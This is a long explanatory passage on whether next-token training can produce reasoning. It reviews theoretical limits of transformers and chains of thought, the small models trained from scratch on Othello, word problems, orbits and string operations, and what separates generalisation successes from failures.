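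Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that, for some texts, such cases are common enough to affect the average loss. Like much of cryptography, their result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, a program can quickly generate texts that no efficient model can predict well. Any efficient model's total loss on these texts exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, so the average excess per token does not approach zero.

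For example, a text might give a long run of scrambled digits and then the short key that generated them. A compression program that reads the whole text can store only the key. A next-token predictor reads the digits before the key, so it has to treat them as random. Mazor and colleagues show that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within two bits per text, to compression programs that keep texts in dictionary order, and a program that stores only the key doesn't preserve that order. Few web pages contain scrambled digits followed by their key, but a page that prints the answer above the working presents a milder version of the same problem.

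### Transformers with and without a chain of thought

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can take in information from earlier positions, and all positions do this at once. This parallel processing makes training fast, but the fixed number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it outputs a token.

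Suppose a language model reads a description of a long series of shuffles of five cups and has to say where the ball is. One way to find the ball is to combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. A network with a fixed number of layers can't finish a long enough list this way, and complexity theorists doubt that there is another method that would let it.

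William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general limit of this sort. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it and related results. If a transformer stores its internal numbers with modest precision and must answer at once, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input. The class includes substantial tasks, such as multiplying two long numbers, but probably not the cups problem.

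A chain of thought removes this limit, because the written tokens carry the result of one pass through the layers to the next. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after each shuffle, so it only has to work out one move at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues, and others proved that transformers that can write intermediate tokens are Turing complete, meaning that with enough tokens they can carry out any computation that a computer can. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem by writing out steps first, even if the same weights can't solve it when the model must answer immediately.

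Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found that the extra steps needn't be written as text. Their looped model runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token. They proved that a looped model can in theory simulate a chain of thought, with one loop for each written step, and that a single layer looped about log n times can combine n shuffles. In one experiment, they trained small models to add up lists of three-digit numbers without showing any working. On lists of 32 numbers, a one-layer model scored 0.0 percent, and the same layer looped 12 times scored 99.6 percent. A model with 12 separate layers, and so about 12 times as many weights, scored 100 percent. For this task, the number of consecutive steps evidently mattered far more than the number of weights.

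Gaitonde and colleagues studied a different limit, how far back in the text a model can use information. Their artificial languages are based on a branching tree. In one, the root has a colour, and each node below it takes a random colour different from its parent's. The text is the bottom row of colours, and the rest of the tree is hidden. Colours far apart in the row can still constrain each other through shared ancestors.

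They proved that if each node has enough children relative to the number of colours, a model that sees only a bounded stretch of recent text will almost always write a row that no correctly coloured tree could have produced. They compare this to code in which each function compiles but the whole program doesn't. A model that can also keep notes can generate the language perfectly with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. It only has to track its place and the colours on the branch above, because the next colour depends on nothing else.

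The proof of failure covers an idealised generator that produces one whole section of the tree at a time. Gaitonde and colleagues tested its predictions on real transformers, for example with rows of 4,096 colours from a tree with three colours and four children per node. The transformers without notes behaved much as the theory predicted, and those with notes matched the true language while using far less of the preceding text. The proof doesn't apply to a model without notes that can use the entire row, so the result is more about saving memory than about solving otherwise impossible problems.

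### Learning from text that spells out the steps

Most of the results so far are about which weights exist, and training might never find them. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of texts that can train a next-token predictor to approximate the function well. This holds even for linear predictors, which are far simpler than transformers. A linear predictor multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results to get a score for each possible next token, and picks the token with the highest score.

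On their own, such predictors are weak. They can't even compute XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Say that the predictor answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. To be right on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), it needs w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, and adding these gives

w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.

To be right on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives

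w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0.

No weights can satisfy both conditions. But suppose the predictor can write one token before its answer, a = (x₁ AND x₂). A linear rule can produce this token, because x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive only when both inputs are 1. Another linear rule can then compute XOR from x₁, x₂ and a.

| x₁ | x₂ | First token: a = x₁ AND x₂ | Answer: x₁ + x₂ − 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
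| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Applying one linear rule directly to the output of another only gives another linear rule. But the predictor selects a token between the two steps, which turns a score into a 0 or 1, and that operation is nonlinear.

Malach extends this from XOR to any efficient program. Such a program can be rewritten as a circuit of simple linear rules, each followed by a threshold that outputs 0 or 1, and the predictor writes one token for each rule. In training, teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, so a long computation becomes many easy learning problems. An error rate of at most 1 in 4,000 on each token is enough to get a whole chain of 200 tokens right 95 percent of the time.

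This requires the predictor to write more text. Malach defines the length complexity of a set of functions, for a given kind of predictor, as the smallest number of tokens the predictor must write to compute all of them, counting the answer. For a linear predictor computing XOR, it is 2. Parity, an extension of XOR, shows how much intermediate tokens can help with learning. The input is n bits, and the answer is whether some unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. If the training data give only inputs and answers, variants of gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. If each example also includes about log n suitable intermediate tokens, even a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently.

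A stronger predictor can combine more bits at each step and so needs fewer tokens, but the difficulty of learning each step rises exponentially with the number of bits it combines. To compute the parity of all 64 bits in a row, a predictor that combines two bits at a time needs 63 tokens, one that combines four needs 21, and one that combines eight needs 9.

Malach also trained a simple network to multiply four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out the steps of long multiplication. The network lacked attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate one token to another. On pairs of numbers it hadn't seen in training, it got 96.9 percent of the products exactly right. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model from 2023, had scored 5.3 percent on the same kind of task. In the permissive sense of reasoning, which requires only correct answers to new problems, the small network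 did well, though only on one narrow task.

If being able to compute any efficient function is enough for reasoning, Malach's theorem refutes the claim that next-token training could never produce a reasoner. But the theorem assumes training texts that spell out every step of a program that does the task, so whoever writes them must already have such a program. Web text includes worked examples, but writers skip the steps they find obvious and rarely record their false starts. The parity example suggests that leaving out steps can make an easy learning problem intractable.

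A target at every token doesn't make up for intermediate steps missing from the text. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) examines texts generated by finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of internal states as they read or write symbols. The learner finds out which symbols could come next at every point, but never sees the machine's state. Under standard assumptions in cryptography and complexity theory, no efficient method, including training a neural network, can learn all such machines, even to an accuracy slightly better than chance. The result concerns the hardest of these machines, so it doesn't rule out learning the patterns that matter in ordinary text.

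### How much the loss rewards an inference

Even when the text contains what a model needs, reasoning has to lower the loss enough for training to favour it. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires an inference, and that learning to make the inference raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by

ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the saving is 0.0022 nats per token. A model with an average loss of 2 nats would improve by about a tenth of one percent.

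A shortcut might achieve most of this reduction in loss. Suppose the inferences are syllogisms, and repeating the word after the first "are" gives the right answer in 90 percent of them. A model that learns this shortcut could raise the probability of the correct token to 0.9 in those cases and leave it at 0.1 in the rest. This would reduce the loss on these tokens by an average of 0.9 × 2.2, or 1.98 nats. Replacing the shortcut with real logic would reduce it by only another 0.22 nats, or 0.00022 nats per token of text.

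These amounts are small, but a training run on ten trillion tokens would include ten billion of these inferences, and the shortcut would get a billion of them wrong. Each error pushes the weights away from the shortcut. Much of the remaining loss is unavoidable, so learning a rare inference may be one of the few improvements still available late in training. Whether the model learns it also depends on how hard it is to learn, which the loss doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning on final answers changes these proportions, because the reward is not averaged over a thousand unrelated tokens.

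*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) was an early attempt to connect loss with ability. It treats classification as sentence completion, which works for many tasks. To find out whether a film review is favourable, one can add "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The paper proves that if a model's loss is within ε of the minimum, a simple linear classifier that uses the model's features can solve such tasks with an error of order √ε. This guarantee is weak, because reducing the error bound tenfold requires reducing the excess loss a hundredfold. The result also covers only text classification, and a task like deciding whether a review is favourable may not require a chain of inferences.

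Cao and Vempala's result bears more directly on reasoning. They imagine a checker that reads a passage and the next k tokens, and looks for some flaw, such as an invalid step in a calculation. If it finds the flaw more often in the model's continuations than in real ones, the model can be changed to make flawed continuations less probable, which always lowers its next-token loss. So if making a model somewhat larger would barely lower its loss, no checker up to a certain size can tell its continuations from real ones with much success. Training doesn't need the checker. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network could check, minimising the loss is enough to get a model that writes correct derivations up to k tokens long.

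The theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The time the network needs may also grow exponentially with k, which Cao and Vempala think is unavoidable for problems like factoring. A model trained to match text that contains errors will match the errors too.

The guarantee is also weaker for rare inferences, because it is an average over every position in the text. If one token in 1,000 needs an inference and the checker reads ten tokens at a time, only about 1 percent of its windows contain such a token. A model could then get every inference wrong and still pass a test that tolerates flaws in 10 percent of windows. A test with a tolerance of 1 percent would begin to detect these errors, but the theorem's bound on network size grows with the fourth power of the strictness,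 so making the test ten times as strict raises the bound by a factor of 10,000.

### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that two models with the same loss can have different abilities. Their models filled in missing words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token, but were trained with cross-entropy loss, as next-token predictors are. The researchers generated sentences from an artificial grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal features to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

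Liu and colleagues trained a model in the usual way, and it had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9 percent on one of these tests. They deliberately trained another model with the same architecture to have less useful features. It reached almost the same loss, 3.206, but scored 83.1 percent. They also considered a hypothetical lookup table that stores the exact probability of every word in every context. It has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but scored only 71.2 percent. A model can therefore predict as well as possible and still have features that are of little use for anything else. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to avoid such solutions, and that models often kept improving on the tests after their loss had stopped falling.

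Saunshi and colleagues found a similar gap in true next-token predictors, on tasks closer to reasoning. They trained models on 250 billion tokens of varied text. One was an ordinary model with 24 layers and a billion weights. Others were the same size but trained with a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers toward similar weights, so that the model resembled a looped one. They also trained a 12-layer model that passed its input through the layers twice. The table's perplexity column gives e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

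| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 layers, similar blocks of 4 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| 24 layers, similar blocks of 6 | 7.40 | 12.0 | 31.0 | 55.8 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |

The "reasoning primitives" are small puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which a model can't answer by recalling facts. The model with similar blocks of four layers solved about seven more maths problems in every hundred than the ordinary model, although its loss was only 0.003 nats per token lower, close to the 0.0022 nats in the invented example above. The looped model predicted text noticeably worse and remembered fewer facts, yet it did better on both kinds of reasoning task. The benefit depended on the strength of the penalty, and with a weaker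 one the score on the reasoning primitives fell to 42.5 percent.

Other changes to training have had similar effects. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) describes a method that adds a model's layers in stages, which made pretraining 25 to 40 percent faster and improved results on reasoning tasks. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so that it favours weights close to the best ones for each source of text over weights that only suit the mixture. In a model with three billion weights, this improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks by up to 15.0 percent, with the same pretraining loss.

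Knowing that developers minimised a model's loss, and even how low it got, doesn't tell us how well the model reasons, because models with equal loss can still differ. The lookup table and a well-trained network could give identical probabilities for every text in the training distribution, yet behave differently when trained further or given unfamiliar input. The models that Saunshi and colleagues compared also differed in their predictions. One model can do better than another on a few tokens that need an inference and slightly worse on thousands of others, with almost no difference in average loss.

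### Do errors accumulate?

The results above mostly concern training. The objection that small errors accumulate concerns generation instead, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun is among those who have made it. It supposes that each token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, whatever came before. The probability of getting through L tokens safely is then

(1 − e) × (1 − e) × … × (1 − e) = (1 − e)ᴸ.

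With e = 0.01 and L = 200, this is about 0.13, which gives the roughly 87 percent chance of error mentioned earlier. For any fixed e above zero, the chance of error approaches 100 percent as the answer gets longer.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the chance of error is the same at every token and that the model can never recover from an error. Neither has to be true. Many tokens in an answer are routine, and a poor word choice often does no harm. If only 10 of the 200 tokens involve a real decision, the chance of a fatal mistake falls to just under 10 percent.

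Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that the model still goes wrong with probability e at each token, but that once it has gone wrong, it notices and repairs the mistake with probability r at each later token. Over a long answer, the chance that it is in error at any given moment settles at

e / (e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is a little under 5 percent, whether the answer has 200 tokens or 20,000. The original argument is the special case in which r is zero. Experiments would have to measure how often real models notice their mistakes, and the rate could be low. Errors can also make further errors more likely, because a model that has made one is continuing text unlike its training data.

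Cao and Vempala present their theorem as an answer to this problem because the network size it requires doesn't depend on the document's length. But their checker always starts from a passage of real text and examines the k tokens that the model adds. The theorem therefore limits how far the model can stray in the k tokens after a real passage, but leaves open how well it performs after generating thousands of tokens.

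The argument from accumulated error applies to people too. Someone who writes a 200-line proof, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake in each line, is likely to make at least one mistake, and mathematicians handle long proofs by rechecking them. If accumulated error showed that language models can't reason, it would show the same about anyone who works in steps and sometimes gets one wrong.

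## Small models trained from scratch to predict the next token

When a commercial language model solves a problem, nobody can check all of its training text for a close copy. Most of these models have also been trained on objectives other than next-token prediction. Some researchers avoid both difficulties by training a small model from random weights, using only next-token prediction, on text they generate themselves. They know every training example, so they can write test problems that weren't among them.

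If a model trained this way solves problems it can't have copied, then next-token training can produce the ability to solve problems of that kind. If a model predicts its text almost perfectly but still fails on such problems, then good prediction doesn't guarantee the ability. A failure is less conclusive than a success, because a different dataset or a deeper network might have produced the ability.

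### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

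Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. The model received no rules, disc colours or picture of the board, and its initial weights held no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 percent of positions from new games, compared with 93.29 percent for the untrained network. A model trained on about 112,000 games between expert players had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

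There are far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues tested for memorisation anyway. They removed every game that began with the move C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new model on 20 million games with the other three. This model predicted an illegal move 0.02 percent of the time in games that began with C5. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training. But the model's input was only moves, and none of the test sequences were in its training data.

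The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They used a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict from the network's internal activations whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of the squares. A probe of the same design, trained on a network with random weights, misclassified about 26 percent, so the best probe's accuracy came at least partly from what the network had learned in training.

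A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network's prediction depends on the board, it should now favour moves that are legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 such changes, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Predictions made without the alteration averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the same altered boards.

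In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach. The network then averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the alteration. This result is the more telling one because no training game leads to such a board, so the network can't have been recalling what usually follows it. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that next-token training yields only statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. Still, tracking a board is a modest achievement. The network learned which moves are allowed, but predicting random games doesn't require learning which moves are good.

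### One board or many local rules

Li and colleagues needed a two-layer probe to read the board from the model's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. This left some suspicion that the two-layer probe was computing part of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a sequel by Nanda and colleagues, found that linear probes do work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They found that the models learned similar features of the board, and reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching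 those features to the board's layout without supervision.

A network could get the board right by using thousands of local rules instead of one general procedure for updating it. One such rule might be "if Black has just played A4, B4 is white and C4 is black, then B4 is now black". A 2024 study by jylin04 and others found something like this, a "bag of heuristics", in Othello-GPT. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite that finding in support of their own, which they reached by a different method.

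Vafa and colleagues tested how a trained model learns a new task from a few examples. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model a little further on a small sample, and examined its guesses for other games. If the model bases its guesses on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same guess, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves had evidently not inclined the model to rely on the board when learning new tasks.

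A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests why. Someone walks along a line of five positions, and the tokens are "left", "right" and "stay". One move is illegal at each end, but all three are legal at the three middle positions. A model can therefore predict which tokens can come next by distinguishing only the left end, the right end and the middle. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as equivalent, both here and in Othello. When the researchers trained models to draw the Othello board, even the incorrect boards often had exactly the right set of legal next moves.

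These results are compatible with Li's. Li's intervention shows that information about the board affects which move the network predicts, while the random-label test shows that the network doesn't use that information when it learns something else. The training objective didn't require it to. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves before each prediction, so it doesn't need to keep a complete board in a form that would help with other tasks.

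### Grade-school problems in trillions of forms

Word problems come closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generates problems like those in grade-school textbooks. A miniature version might read: "Each cupboard holds twice as many pens as each desk. Each desk holds 3 more pens than each shelf. Each shelf holds 4 pens. How many pens does each desk hold?" The solver has to use the number of pens on each shelf to work out the number in each desk, and can ignore the cupboards. The real problems give the sentences in random order and can include up to 28 directly stated quantities. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers run from 0 to 22 and then start again at 0.

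Each training text consisted of a problem and a worked solution. The solution computed only the quantities needed for the answer, one operation at a time, in an order that works. The main model was a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and about 100 million weights.

The researchers ruled out memorisation in several ways. Not counting differences in numbers, names or sentence order, solutions with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion forms, far more than the model could store. The program also gave each form a code number and used separate ranges of codes for training and testing, so no test solution had the same form as a training solution. Finally, the training problems needed at most 21 operations, while some test problems needed 28 to 32.

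The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models of three shapes. A solution counted only if the answer and every step were right.

| Model | Up to 21 operations | Exactly 21 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 1,920 units wide | 97.0 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| 12 layers, 768 units wide | 100 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 84.3 |
| 20 layers, 576 units wide | 100 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 87.4 |

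The 12-layer model wrote correct 28-step solutions 96 percent of the time, although its training data contained no solutions of that length. Its accuracy declined gradually as the problems grew longer. The 4-layer model did much worse, although it had about twice as many weights as the 20-layer one. The number of layers mattered even though all the models wrote out their steps.

The likely reason is that part of the work never appears in the text. The model must identify which quantities matter before it writes the first line of a solution, or it will waste steps on irrelevant ones. People usually identify them by working backwards from the question, but the training solutions never showed this search. Even so, the model wrote almost no unnecessary steps on ordinary test problems. This goes beyond Malach's theorem, which assumes that the training text spells out every step.

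Ye and colleagues used probes to look for the hidden planning. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether a given quantity was needed. Its accuracy was 99.6 percent on 21-operation problems and 95.5 percent on 32-operation ones, while probes on an untrained network did much worse. Another probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another with about 99 percent accuracy, even for quantities irrelevant to the answer and before the question had appeared. The solutions never required that information, so the model had learned more than its training text made necessary.

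The model's mistakes fit this account. When the researchers changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes computed an unnecessary quantity. In roughly 80 percent of these cases on the harder dataset, the probe had already classified the quantity as necessary. Many errors therefore began in the planning and not in the random choice of a token. The evidence is correlational, and so weaker than for Othello, because the researchers read the plan from the network but didn't alter it to see whether the solution would change.

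The model meets the permissive standard of reasoning on these problems, since it gets new ones right. It also partly meets the standard that each step must support the next. But the experiment removed much of what makes real problems hard. The sentences follow templates, no problem depends on common sense (such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter), and every solution has the same format. The training text also contained only problems of this kind, so reasoning made up a far larger share of the loss than it would in text from the web. Ye and colleagues decline to apply the results directly to models like GPT-4.

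### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also studied a model that predicts very well without learning the theory one might expect. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides. The researchers asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits arrives at Newton's law, on which the force between a planet and its sun is

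F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals, and turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

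The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet, with poor results. They used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predicted forces, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules that fit particular parts of the data.

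The test may explain part of this failure. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so it is hard to infer the strength of the force on the planet from a list of positions. The comparison model had the masses as input. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a model that fitted ellipses perfectly could predict the next position without Newton's law.

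Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how the model received its data. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts with its own random representation, so before training, the representations of neighbouring positions are no more alike than those of distant ones. The researchers could only roughly recover the coordinates from these representations in the trained model that Vafa's team had released. Without accurate coordinates, a network can't accurately work out distances, and the force depends on distance.

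They therefore trained new models on actual coordinates, with some noise added for stability, and varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network almost perfectly, but the force only approximately. With two positions it was the other way round. Elementary mechanics explains the second result. If Δt is a short time step, then

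next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Simple curve-fitting can't determine an ellipse from two points, so a model given only two points must compute something close to the force.

This reply shows that a transformer can come to represent Newton's force, but not that next-token prediction will lead it to do so. The new models minimised the squared distance between predicted and actual positions rather than cross-entropy on tokens. Liu and colleagues also found that models with a long history predicted more accurately than those with a short one, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. When the whole history is available, better prediction therefore favours Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. A critic can fairly say that the objective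 didn't lead the network to the deeper theory, though a defender can answer that Kepler's work was also reasoning.

### Old steps in new combinations

Written steps helped the word-problem models, but steps can look like reasoning when they aren't. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One, called "rotate" here, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task combines two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

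The models got every chain right when the combination had occurred in training. But when Zhao and colleagues trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, accuracy was 0.01 percent. The errors had a pattern. For example, rotating APPLE by 13 letters twice should give NCCYR and then APPLE again, but a model that had never seen this combination got the first step right and the final answer wrong. The researchers attribute this to the model continuing with the most similar task it had learned, rotating and then shifting, which would give CCYRN.

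In another test, models trained only on "rotate, then shift" had to do "shift, then rotate". They always got the answer right, because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), but they always got the intermediate string wrong, because they wrote the one for the order they had learned. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of pattern-matching. It is, but nothing in the training could have taught the models to do otherwise, because the instruction had always been the same and attending to it would not have lowered the loss.

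The models were brittle in other ways. Those trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number, and adding a meaningless token to a problem reduced accuracy. But the models quickly learned the new combination during further training in which it made up only about 0.015 percent of the data, so what they had already learned about the two operations was evidently close to what they needed.

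Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which in outline says

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. The theorem is an upper limit. It guarantees success when Δ is small but doesn't predict failure when Δ is large. If no test problem can occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is true of any model, good or bad. That was the situation for Ye's 32-operation problems, on which the models did well.

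The blogger Sean Goedecke objected that the models were too small and that the tasks are computation, not reasoning, because they give a model no chance to notice a wrong turn and try something else. The objection about size is weaker now that the study includes models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and reports similar trends after fine-tuning existing models of 8 and 14 billion. He is right that the experiment doesn't test whether a model can change course. But applying two familiar operations in a new order is part of most reasoning, and a model that can't do it has failed at something basic.

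### Long-winded solutions can teach better

A model may even learn more easily from a solution that allows for wrong turns. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with 28.5 million weights to find the cheapest route through a network. The network is like a map of towns in up to seven columns, with toll roads from each column to the next. Each training example gave a map, a worked search and the best route.

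Without the worked search, the model learned small maps but failed to generalise to new ones with seven columns, even after about 340,000 examples. With it, performance on those maps improved greatly. (Bachmann and Nagarajan had found that transformers trained without such steps often fail on another simple-looking route problem, the path-star graph.)

The main experiment compared two ways of searching a map for the best route. The efficient method finds the best route to every town in the first column, then the second, and so on, in about 33 steps on average. The other follows one route as far as it goes, then returns to try alternatives, and revises earlier results whenever it finds a better route to a town. Both methods find the best route, but the second takes about 58 steps. When models were trained on the same number of tokens, the one that learned the inefficient method found the best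 route more often, although it had trained on about a third fewer maps. The gap was larger when both models trained on the same number of maps.

In the successful solutions, each step usually extended the one just written, which makes the next token easier to predict. In the efficient method, many partial routes are equally ready to be extended, and the examples took them in random order. The model can't predict a random choice, however well it has learned the method. Alberghi and colleagues found that models that were more confident about each next token also tended to find better routes. Length alone didn't explain the benefit. Writing every step of the efficient method twice made the results slightly worse, and the model learned less from a search that chose its next road at random than from the efficient method, even though the random search was longer.

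The training objective made one correct method easier to learn than another, for reasons unrelated to which was better. It did not have the effect critics usually describe, since the model could still learn a systematic search. The result comes from a single artificial task, so models might learn other kinds of solution on other problems.

The method of choosing each token also affected the results. One model had been trained on solutions in which steps were repeated at random. When it always wrote the most probable token, it fell into loops and found the best route only 18 percent of the time. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the same model, with the same weights, found the best route 81 percent of the time. A test that used only the first method would have badly underestimated what the model had learned.

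### What separates the successes from the failures

One difference is the variety of the training data. Zhao's models trained on at most three combinations of two operations, so they could learn each combination as a separate task. Ye's models trained on so many forms of problem that they could succeed only by learning the parts and how they fit together.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of difference systematically. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions, such as sorting a string's letters or keeping only its vowels, and held back some sequences for the test. Six functions make 46,656 sequences of length six, so the researchers could hold back many of them and still show each function in every position and next to every other function. When they made this coverage gradually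 less even, accuracy fell steadily as functions appeared in positions, or beside neighbours, that had been rare in training. Zhao's test was an extreme case. With only two operations, holding back "rotate, then rotate" removes every example of that pair.

The models also differ in whether they show their intermediate steps. Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained to give only the final output could appear to handle new sequences of operations, but mainly when the new sequence was equivalent to one from training. For example, sorting a word and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order. When the researchers removed such overlaps, these models' accuracy dropped to near zero. This would also explain why Zhao's models could get the right answer from the wrong intermediate string.

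*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why written steps help. It proves that a model's error on a complete task is at most the sum of its errors on the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps. A model may therefore solve a long problem of an unfamiliar kind if every step is of a familiar kind and the model rarely gets such steps wrong. In the paper's experiments, models trained with written steps solved longer, unfamiliar combinations, while models trained without them didn't. Results on grade-school word problems were consistent with this.

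The theorem requires the model's context at each step to contain everything needed for the next step, in a form like that of the training examples. This condition may explain Zhao's failures. Liang and colleagues found it crucial for the text to track the current state explicitly. Zhao's models had the intermediate string, but they still had to work out what to do with it from a two-part instruction they had never seen. The whole context was new to the network, even though a person would find the second rotation familiar.

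This makes it hard to judge by eye how far a test problem is from the training problems. A 32-operation problem looks further from a 21-operation one than "rotate, then rotate" does from "rotate, then shift", but the longer problem consists of steps the model was trained on in many contexts. A problem can also look new when it isn't. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an existing model with 8 billion weights, and tested whether it could predict the output of computer programs. It did significantly better when the fine-tuning examples included different programs that computed the same function as those in the test.

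## Experiments that change the training objective

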